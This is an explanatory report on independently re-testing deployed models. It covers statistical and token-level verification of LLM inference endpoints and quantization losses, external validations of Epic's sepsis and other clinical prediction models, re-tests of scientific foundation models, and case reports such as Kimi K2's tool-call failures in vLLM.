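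The real test uses many more answers and compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. In simulations, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used 25 prompts, each an extract from Wikipedia for the model to continue, with an average of ten answers per prompt. They set the test to have a 5% chance of flagging an unchanged model. It detected lower-precision weights and watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in the text, with a median probability of 77.4%. It could also detect light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were about programming and the prompts were not.

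They then audited 31 endpoints from nine providers in the summer of 2024. The endpoints served four versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. To avoid penalising a normal choice of precision, the test flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. It flagged 11 of the 31. Each set of prompts cost less than a dollar to run.

Some differences were large. The MMD between the original Llama 3 8B and Perplexity's version was about the same as that between the original and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Perplexity's answers also varied less between attempts. But the test does not identify the cause of a difference, which could be lower precision, an unreported decoding setting or something else.

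### Replaying the endpoint's tokens

The MMD test compares whole answers, so it needs several answers to each prompt. DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, checks one answer token by token. A verifier runs the endpoint's answer through a trusted copy of the model and calculates which token the copy would have chosen at each position after the same preceding text. One early disagreement therefore does not make all the later tokens count as errors.

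Many engines choose a random token by adding random noise to each token's raw score and taking the highest total. The noise depends on a starting number called a seed. If the verifier knows the seed, it can reproduce the noise and calculate

divergence = [s(r) + T × g(r)] − [s(c) + T × g(c)].

In this formula, r is the token the trusted copy chooses, c is the token the endpoint returned, s is a token's raw score in the trusted copy, g is its random noise and T is the temperature. The divergence is zero if the two tokens are the same. At temperature zero, the noise terms disappear, so the verifier doesn't need the seed.

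Suppose the endpoint returns "improving" at temperature zero, while the trusted copy gives "stable" a raw score of 14.2 and "improving" 14.1. The divergence is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If the trusted copy gave "improving" only 11.2, the divergence would be 3.0, and rounding would be a less likely explanation. The verifier averages the divergence over many tokens, capping extreme values, and compares the average with results from installations known to be acceptable.

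With about 300 tokens, DiFR distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit original with an AUROC above 0.999. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a smaller change, which kept the weights at 16 bits but stored the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits. The method requires the weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed model. A dishonest provider could also pass a temperature-zero check by running the correct model only for requests with that setting.

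### Full-precision and 8-bit endpoints

Quantization cuts the provider's costs, so it is a common reason for an endpoint to differ from the original model. Cai and colleagues measured its effect by testing models at their original precision and in FP8, an 8-bit format. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, before and after quantization.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
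|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.1 → 58.7 | 36.0 → 32.3 | 9.0 → 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 62.3 | 65.4 → 61.6 | 20.4 → 15.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9 → 71.9 | 81.8 → 79.5 | 33.3 → 32.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2 → 77.8 | 88.4 → 87.5 | 35.6 → 35.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.2 → 82.0 | 86.8 → 86.9 | 37.4 → 37.7 |

The two large models lost almost nothing, while the small ones lost about one to five points in mathematics. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because the researchers ran the mathematics tests only four times and the original Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 4.7 points between runs. General knowledge scores hardly changed for any model, so a quick multiple-choice test could miss a loss in mathematical ability.

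*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) found larger losses in a test of 78 live endpoints from 33 providers. Nineteen of the endpoints served gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Thirteen ran it in BF16, and the other six were cheaper or faster versions that ran it in FP8. On average, the FP8 endpoints scored 5.5 points lower than the BF16 endpoints on MATH-500 and 9.0 points lower on AIME 2025. General knowledge tests again showed little difference.

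Gao, Wang and Yu also scored each endpoint's fidelity, which measures how closely its token probabilities match those of a reference endpoint and has a maximum of 100. The BF16 endpoints averaged 99.7 and the 8-bit ones 92.1. They present fidelity as a way to detect quantization that a provider has not disclosed, but this comparison shows only that it separates known groups, because the 8-bit endpoints had labels such as "Turbo", "Fast" or "FP8".

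The *Token Arena* results do not isolate the effect of precision. Different companies ran the endpoints on different hardware, probably with different engines and settings, which could account for some of the gap. *Token Arena* also gives the range of AIME scores among the 19 endpoints as 12.5 points in the text but 9.5 in a table. Cai and colleagues compared two versions of each model directly, but their models were older and their tests mostly easier. Together, the two studies suggest that an 8-bit model can be nearly as good as the original on many tasks, but that adopters who need a model for difficult mathematics should test for a loss.

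### Whether a different endpoint is a worse one

An endpoint can fail a comparison with the original weights without giving worse answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin checked this with automatically graded programming tasks. Differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Several pairs of versions had very different outputs but similar accuracy. Often both performed poorly, with one writing incorrect code and the other producing nonsense.

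Karvonen and colleagues ran the original weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, in both vLLM and Transformers. Relative to the original weights in vLLM, the average divergence was 0.06 for the same weights in Transformers and 0.05 for a 4-bit version in vLLM. By this measure, changing the software altered the output slightly more than reducing the weights to 4 bits did. The two engines agreed closely for the two smaller models in the study.

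A verifier therefore has to decide which differences to accept before setting a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues considered the Transformers gap too large to be ordinary noise and left it out of their main baseline for this model. They stress that the decision is up to the user. Someone reproducing an experiment may want to reject the Transformers version, while someone who needs good answers may have no reason to.

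The same caution applies to Karvonen and colleagues' audit of five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's endpoint was close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to an 8-bit version, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of their divergence. Karvonen and colleagues describe a high divergence score as evidence of a different specification, not of lower quality. Such a difference can still be harmful, since Pape and colleagues found that a single extra marker lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K by more than eight points.

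Passing the test doesn't prove that an endpoint is faithful either. When Cai and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing to 8-bit versions of smaller models, its power (the probability of detecting a real change) stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the power of a test that flags 5% of endpoints at random. The test worked better on larger models, but failed when the simulated provider sent only a fifth of requests to the 8-bit version. These results are much weaker than the median power of 0.774 in the original simulations, so adopters should measure the test's power on the model and prompts they plan to use, for example by quantizing a local copy and checking how often the test flags it.

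Cai and colleagues also warn of false alarms, because different inference engines can produce large MMDs even when a reputable provider serves the right model. They mention Together.ai, although all of its endpoints passed the 2024 audit. Such an alarm is false only if it is taken to mean that the provider replaced the weights, since the outputs really do differ.

An adopter has to mark an endpoint's answers to find out whether it is worse for a particular purpose. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing results for each question, which allows a paired comparison. Suppose an adopter puts 500 questions to both the original weights and an endpoint, and only one of the two answers correctly on 40 of them. If the endpoint is wrong on 26 of those 40 and right on 14, its accuracy is 2.4 percentage points lower, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. If it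 is wrong on 30 and right on 10, its accuracy is 4 points lower, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

When a language model chooses tokens at random, the adopter should repeat each question several times so that one unlucky answer doesn't count as a loss. The adopter should also save the endpoint's answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin point out that these can serve as the reference in a later test of the same endpoint, so the adopter can detect a change even when the weights are not public.

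## Independent re-tests in hospitals and research laboratories

In an independent re-test, someone other than the developer runs the model on new patients, cells or materials. Comparisons between inference engines, by contrast, keep the test data fixed.

The Epic Sepsis Model has one of the longest public records of re-tests. Epic Systems sells hospitals electronic health record software that comes with prediction models. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call the model perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. The first version, from 2018, uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score between 0 and 100 every few minutes, and each hospital chooses the score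 that triggers an alert. Epic developed it on data from three health care organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

### The first re-test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the sepsis model's scores for 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

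At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so the positive predictive value was 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of all sepsis cases.

Doctors were already treating many of the patients the model flagged. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. Those 183 were 7% of all sepsis cases. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) instead reports that the model caught 7% of the cases clinicians missed, which is a different quantity.

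### Three suspected causes

One suspected cause is Epic's definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. Billing practices vary between hospitals, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

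Another suspected cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model can perform well by detecting that suspicion. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, using each patient's highest score but varying which scores were included.

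| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores calculated after the patient already had sepsis, so it is weak evidence of how well the model predicts sepsis. The last row counts an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

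The AUROC may have fallen from 0.62 to 0.47 because the Epic model relied on clinicians' orders, or because removing the later scores left it with less information about each patient. To distinguish between these explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger drop (0.15 compared with 0.09) suggests that it depended partly on clinicians' orders. Before the sepsis criteria were met, the Epic model was barely more accurate than the simple one.

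Differences between hospitals are the third suspected cause. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model on over 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained each hospital's figures. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%.

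Even the best of these results was below Epic's range, so the mix of patients at Michigan is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Kamran and colleagues' results show that changing which scores are counted can change the AUROC by more than this gap, for the same patients and model.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning a hospital needs to do first. It also said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

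The objection about the threshold is weak because a different threshold would have left the AUROC at 0.63. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would still have missed at least the 67% of cases it missed at 6. Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's operations committee had chosen 6 for its alerts and that Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8.

The point about the 183 patients is fair, but whether finding them justifies 6,971 alerts depends on how much staff time and unnecessary treatment the alerts lead to. According to MedCity News, Epic also cited a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system in which the model was more accurate than the early warning score in use there. That result is compatible with Michigan's, because a poor model can still be better than what a hospital already has.

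### Pooled results for Epic's models

Patel and colleagues combined the published re-tests of several Epic models. The table compares the pooled AUROCs with those Epic reported.

| Model | Reported by Epic | Re-tests, pooled | Re-tests, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
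| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) | Not applicable |

The pooled sepsis figure combines 11 results totaling 922,754 patients, but those results are not all independent. Nine come from Lyons and colleagues. The other two come from the same Michigan hospital and cover overlapping periods, so many hospitalizations were probably counted twice.

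The Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care, is the clearest counterexample. Its pooled AUROC was almost exactly what Epic had reported, but an individual adopter could still have seen worse performance. Within the Yale New Haven health system, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 at one hospital to 0.85 at another, and in one group of 500 COVID patients it was 0.63.

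Some of the shortfalls may reflect the choice of patients. Two of the three re-tests of the End-of-Life Care Index included only people with cancer, who are harder to rank because their risks of dying are more similar. The AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.73 in these groups and 0.82 in a large group of adults aged 65 or older. Even 0.82 is well below Epic's 0.89, so testing only cancer patients cannot be the only cause.

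### Version 2 at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which combines many decision trees and can be fine-tuned on a hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems.

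| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests of version 2. Three of the four systems reached at least 0.83, and Michigan fell just short. Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits, and at one site it slightly exceeded the range Epic had once claimed for it. All four systems had fine-tuned version 2, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new design and how much from local data.

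The second row shows why a hospital cannot copy another's alert threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would catch more of Emory's cases but also raise more false alarms there. The score is not a probability, and each system's fine-tuning may have changed what a given score means. The patients also differ. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large referral hospitals, whose patients stay longer and more often develop sepsis after admission, and sepsis that starts after admission is harder to predict.

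The positive predictive value depends on how common sepsis is, as the formula for a changed frequency of outcomes shows. With Michigan's figures,

positive predictive value = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 13%.

Among 10,000 visits, this means 246 correct alarms and about 1,630 false ones. If sepsis occurred in only 1.8% of visits, as at MetroHealth, and the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the result would be

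(0.60 × 0.018) / (0.60 × 0.018 + 0.17 × 0.982) = 6%.

MetroHealth's actual predictive value was 20%, because its specificity was 96% instead of 83%. Its patients without sepsis were easier to identify, which more than made up for the lower incidence of sepsis. An adopter who adjusts a published predictive value only for local incidence can therefore be wrong by a factor of three.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

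### Scoring by patient or by prediction

The AUROCs in the four-system table are calculated with each hospital visit as one case. The model succeeds if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold, however early. The alternative is to treat every score as a separate prediction, so that a score above the threshold is correct only if sepsis begins within a fixed time. If a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday and sepsis begins on Wednesday, the first method counts a success, but the second, with a limit of 12 hours, counts Monday's alert as a false alarm.

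The difference is large. These are the results for Michigan with the same threshold throughout.

| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By patient | 0.82 | 60% | 13% |
| By prediction, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75 | 22% | 3% |
| By prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 25% | 2% |

Across the four systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 high scores for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts, but most of those remaining would still be false.

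Scoring by patient also makes hospitals with long stays look worse. With the four-hour limit, specificity by prediction was 96% at both Michigan and MetroHealth, but specificity by patient was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. A typical Michigan patient had 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth, and so had many more chances to trigger a false alarm.

The time limit also matters for the original model. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Version 1 raised alerts in 7,183 of them. Only 7.6% of the alerts were correct if sepsis had to follow within six hours, compared with 31.4% if sepsis at any time during the visit counted. The second figure is generous, because in half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

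*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two evaluation methods on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. The researchers used version 2 of the sepsis model without local training and hid its scores from staff. The model still performed well at a new site when evaluated by patient, with an AUROC of 0.86. The AUROC was only 0.62 when evaluated by prediction, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

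Tuttle and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how the patient method selects scores. It uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore leaves out false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days), which gave them less time to trigger a false alarm.

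Tuttle and colleagues' AUROC of 0.62 is not directly comparable with the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong, Currey and colleagues found with a 12-hour limit. Tuttle and colleagues used the untrained version, and they calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission before averaging the results. Most sepsis began in the first 12 hours, and scores were also highest soon after arrival. Pooling all hours therefore raises the AUROC because early scores rank above later ones, and an hour-by-hour analysis removes that effect.

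When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell further, to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later, more useful alert. A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch can reasonably start from the patient-level result, but a hospital that plans to interrupt nurses with alerts needs the prediction-level result, calculated with its own muting rule.

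### Single-cell models without fine-tuning

Kamran and colleagues compared the Epic model with a simple model, which showed how much of the Epic model's accuracy the simple model could not match. Several re-tests of scientific models make the same kind of comparison.

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in individual cells. Geneformer and scGPT are encoders, each pretrained on data from about 30 million cells. Their developers mainly expected users to fine-tune them, but a biologist looking for unknown cell types has no labels to fine-tune with. Kedzierska and colleagues therefore tested both models without further training in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (2025).

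They asked whether cells of the same type had similar representations, and whether the representations removed batch effects, the technical differences between experiments. The simplest baseline kept only the genes whose activity varied most between cells. They also included two established methods, Harmony and scVI.

The pretrained models scGPT and Geneformer generally grouped cell types less well than the alternatives tested, although scGPT did well on one set of blood cells. Simply selecting variable genes scored best at removing batch effects, and Geneformer did poorly on most datasets.

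The re-test doesn't contradict the developers' results for fine-tuned models, because it evaluated the models without fine-tuning. Geneformer's developers have released newer versions pretrained on about 104 million cells. A biologist who wants to use one of them without fine-tuning can repeat the comparison with little effort, because selecting variable genes takes no training.

### Predicting the effects of gene perturbations

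Biologists also want to predict what happens to a cell when they switch a gene on or off. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five pretrained single-cell models and two other deep learning models on this task in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025). Unlike Kedzierska and colleagues, they trained the models on the task.

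One experiment used cells in which researchers had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the other pairs. The baseline added the effects of activating each gene in the pair alone. For example, if activating gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair.

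All seven models had substantially larger errors than the baseline that adds the individual effects of the two parts of each pair. This baseline cannot predict interactions, in which a pair has more or less effect than that sum, so the researchers examined interactions separately. None of the models found them better than a second baseline, which predicted no change from untreated cells.

None of the models consistently did better than predicting the average effect of the other perturbations when tested on genes they had never seen activated or switched off. A simple linear model did better when it could use perturbation data from a different type of cell, so pretraining on measurements of other perturbations helped more than pretraining on large collections of unperturbed cells.

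A later paper, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025), argues that common error measures favour predicting the average. Most genes hardly respond to a given perturbation, so an average prediction has a small total error even if it misses the few that do. On measures that weight the responding genes more heavily, the deep learning models did better than the average. This weakens the earlier result for unseen genes, but a model that beats the average may still be worse than adding two known effects. Anyone adopting a model should compare it with the simplest method available for the same task, using an error measure that reflects the planned experiment.

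### General-purpose interatomic potentials

An interatomic potential calculates the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Machine learning potentials approximate quantum mechanical calculations with far less computation, and general-purpose ones cover most of the periodic table. In *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared three general-purpose potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, with the quantum mechanical calculations they are meant to replace.

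All three models tended to predict energies and forces that were too low for surfaces, defects, vibrating crystals and atoms moving through a solid. Their training data came mostly from atoms near their resting positions, where forces are small, and included few of the high-energy arrangements that these problems involve.

If an atom is held by a spring of stiffness k, its energy at a distance x from its resting position is ½kx² and the force on it is kx. If a model underestimates k by 20%, the energy and force are 20% too low. The vibration frequency is about 11% too low because it depends on the square root of k.

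A small error in a predicted energy can cause a much larger error in the predicted speed of a process. The rate at which an atom hops over an energy barrier E is proportional to exp(−E/k_BT), where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, k_BT is about 0.026 electronvolts. If the true barrier is 0.40 electronvolts and the model predicts 0.32, the predicted rate is about 22 times too high. Someone using the model to choose a battery material could then greatly overestimate how fast ions move through it.

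The errors are easy to correct because they mostly go in the same direction. Deng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single additional quantum mechanical calculation could remove much of the softening. Their re-test was only partly independent, since Deng and several of the colleagues had created CHGNet.

Developers have since trained potentials on data with many more atoms far from their resting positions, such as Meta's OMat24 dataset. *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials are ready for phonons* (Loew and colleagues, 2025) tested seven potentials on the vibrations of about 10,000 materials. Some were highly accurate, but others had large errors even though they predicted energies and forces well near the resting positions. A good score on relaxed crystals is therefore not enough to choose a potential for simulating heat, defects or moving ions.

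### Selection, definitions and effects on patients

Researchers choose which models to re-test, so the published results cannot show how often reused models fail. Researchers are drawn to widely used models with suspicious records, which may make failures look more common than they are. Patel and colleagues note that hospitals may be less likely to publish poor results, which would have the opposite effect. Their review also included only studies that reported an AUROC, which Ostermayer and colleagues' unfavourable study did not. Most of the sepsis results come from large health systems with their own research staff, which may differ from smaller hospitals in their patients and their ability to tune a model.

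Re-tests that use different definitions of the outcome are also hard to compare. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system without showing the scores to staff. They compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
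| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

This range is almost as wide as the range across the four health systems, even though the model and the patients were the same here. The choice of patients mattered even more. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all visits were by emergency patients who went home. Only 0.3% of them had sepsis, and these easy cases raised the overall AUROC. A hospital that plans to use the model mainly on admitted patients should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

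An active alert can also affect the outcome used to judge it. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but sepsis rates did not change noticeably after version 2 replaced version 1. Silent tests such as Dutta's avoid the problem because doctors don't see the alerts.

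A model's accuracy doesn't show whether patients benefit, and the direct evidence is mixed. Epic (2021) cites an independent study in which its sepsis warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Dutta and colleagues describe another, by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. They caution that the study compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes, so the hospital may have started recording milder cases. Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

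These findings could all be correct, since an alert helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it and would not have acted without it. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) calls for randomised or similarly controlled studies of patient outcomes before hospitals adopt such models routinely. A hospital could run such a study by introducing the alerts on randomly chosen wards first and comparing deaths, time to treatment and antibiotic use between those wards and the ones without alerts.

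## Case reports: how four failures were found

The four case reports cover a language model that rarely called its tools, an eye-screening system that rejected many clinic photographs, a speech model that added sentences nobody had spoken, and a hosted model that its developer served incorrectly.

### Kimi K2 on the vLLM engine

Kimi K2 is an open language model from Moonshot AI. It is known for its tool calls, which are structured outputs that trigger actions in the surrounding software, such as a web search. Moonshot checks these calls with a test of 4,000 requests. vLLM's post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* lists 1,286 and 1,301 valid tool calls for Moonshot's own two endpoints, with none in the wrong format. The engineer who wrote the post ran the test on the downloaded weights in vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls.

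The first clue was that many requests ended in ordinary text when they should have led to a tool call. Nothing had crashed, and the counts for this run total 3,997 finished requests, the same number as after the repairs. A monitor that tracked only whether requests finished would therefore have shown no problem.

To find the cause, the engineer built each prompt outside vLLM with the model's own chat template, then sent the finished text to a lower-level interface that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights and the engine were the same both times, so the main fault was in how vLLM built the prompt. After further checks of the prompts and raw outputs, the engineer had found three causes in total.

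1. The prompt lacked a marker. It should end with one that opens the assistant's turn, but Kimi's template adds this marker only if it receives a certain option. Kimi's code accepted the option through a catch-all for extra settings, while vLLM, for security, passes on only the options that a model's code lists by name. vLLM dropped the option without a warning, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply. Moonshot added the option's name to the model's files, and the engineer submitted a change to vLLM that lets standard template options through.
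2. An empty message turned into a list. Messages that contain an earlier tool call often have no other text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty entry. Kimi's template expected plain text, so it copied the list's programming notation into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.
3. The parser was too strict. Every tool call has an identifier, such as "functions.search:2". If the conversation contained identifiers in another system's style, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser split the identifier at the full stop, failed when there was none, and discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's own service rewrites old identifiers before they reach the model, and its engineers recommend that adopters do the same.

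The post gives two figures for valid calls after the fixes, 971 in the text and 1,007 in a table. The error counts beside them also differ (316 and 318), so the two sets of figures may come from separate runs. By either count, valid calls rose more than fourfold, but about a quarter of attempted calls still failed.

Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available for the current request. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the model's tool calls to the available tools. vLLM had no equivalent. Part of the official score therefore came from software that adopters don't get when they download the weights.

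### Moonshot's vendor verifier

The engineer used an early version of Moonshot's test of companies that host its models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains that customers tend to choose a provider by speed and cost and can overlook differences in accuracy. EvalScope's *K2 Verifier* describes the method, which sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint and compares the results with those from Moonshot's service.

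The main score, F1, combines two percentages. After the repairs, 82.0% of the requests on which vLLM produced a tool call were ones where the official service had produced one too (the precision). vLLM also produced a call on 85.2% of the requests where the official service had (the recall). Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 83.6%.

The standard here is the official service's behaviour, so an endpoint loses points for answering without a tool even when its answer is just as good.

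Moonshot later found problems that a test of tool calls could not explain. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* recounts that users reported odd benchmark scores after the release of its K2 Thinking model. Many of these came from wrong decoding settings, so Moonshot made its own service enforce the right ones. It then noticed a large gap between its service's scores and another company's on one benchmark, tested more providers and found that such gaps were widespread. It released a broader verifier with six checks alongside its K2.6 model.

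| Check | What it tests | Faults it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the endpoint enforces settings such as temperature | Wrong decoding settings; the other checks start only after this one passes |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, in about five minutes | A broken connection between image input and model |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
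| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with very long answers | Quantization losses and faults in the model's stored working memory, which short tests can miss |
| K2VV ToolCall | When the model calls a tool, and in what format | Tool errors, which compound over a long task |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks | Failures that appear only when the model works as an agent |

For AIME, Moonshot averages scores over 32 attempts, which reduces the random variation that Yuan and colleagues found on this kind of test. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. That is practical for a hosting company, but an adopter with one application may prefer to run only the checks that match it. Moonshot also competes with the providers it grades. Outsiders can repeat five of the six checks, but Moonshot has not released the SWE-Bench check because it depends on a separate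 test environment.

### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Strong evidence supported Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues tested it on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018). The system detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against their 98%.

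This external validation used patients from the country where clinics would use the system, but it tested only part of what the system would have to do there. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues left 4,595 of 29,943 images out of the accuracy test because the system, the local grader or both had judged them too poor to grade. The photographs also came from an archive, so the study did not test the system with patients waiting for results.

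*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened when nurses used the system with patients. The researchers, most of them from Google, visited 11 clinics over eight months, watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses. Because they were studying daily use, they didn't have to wait for a complaint or a drop in a score before looking for problems.

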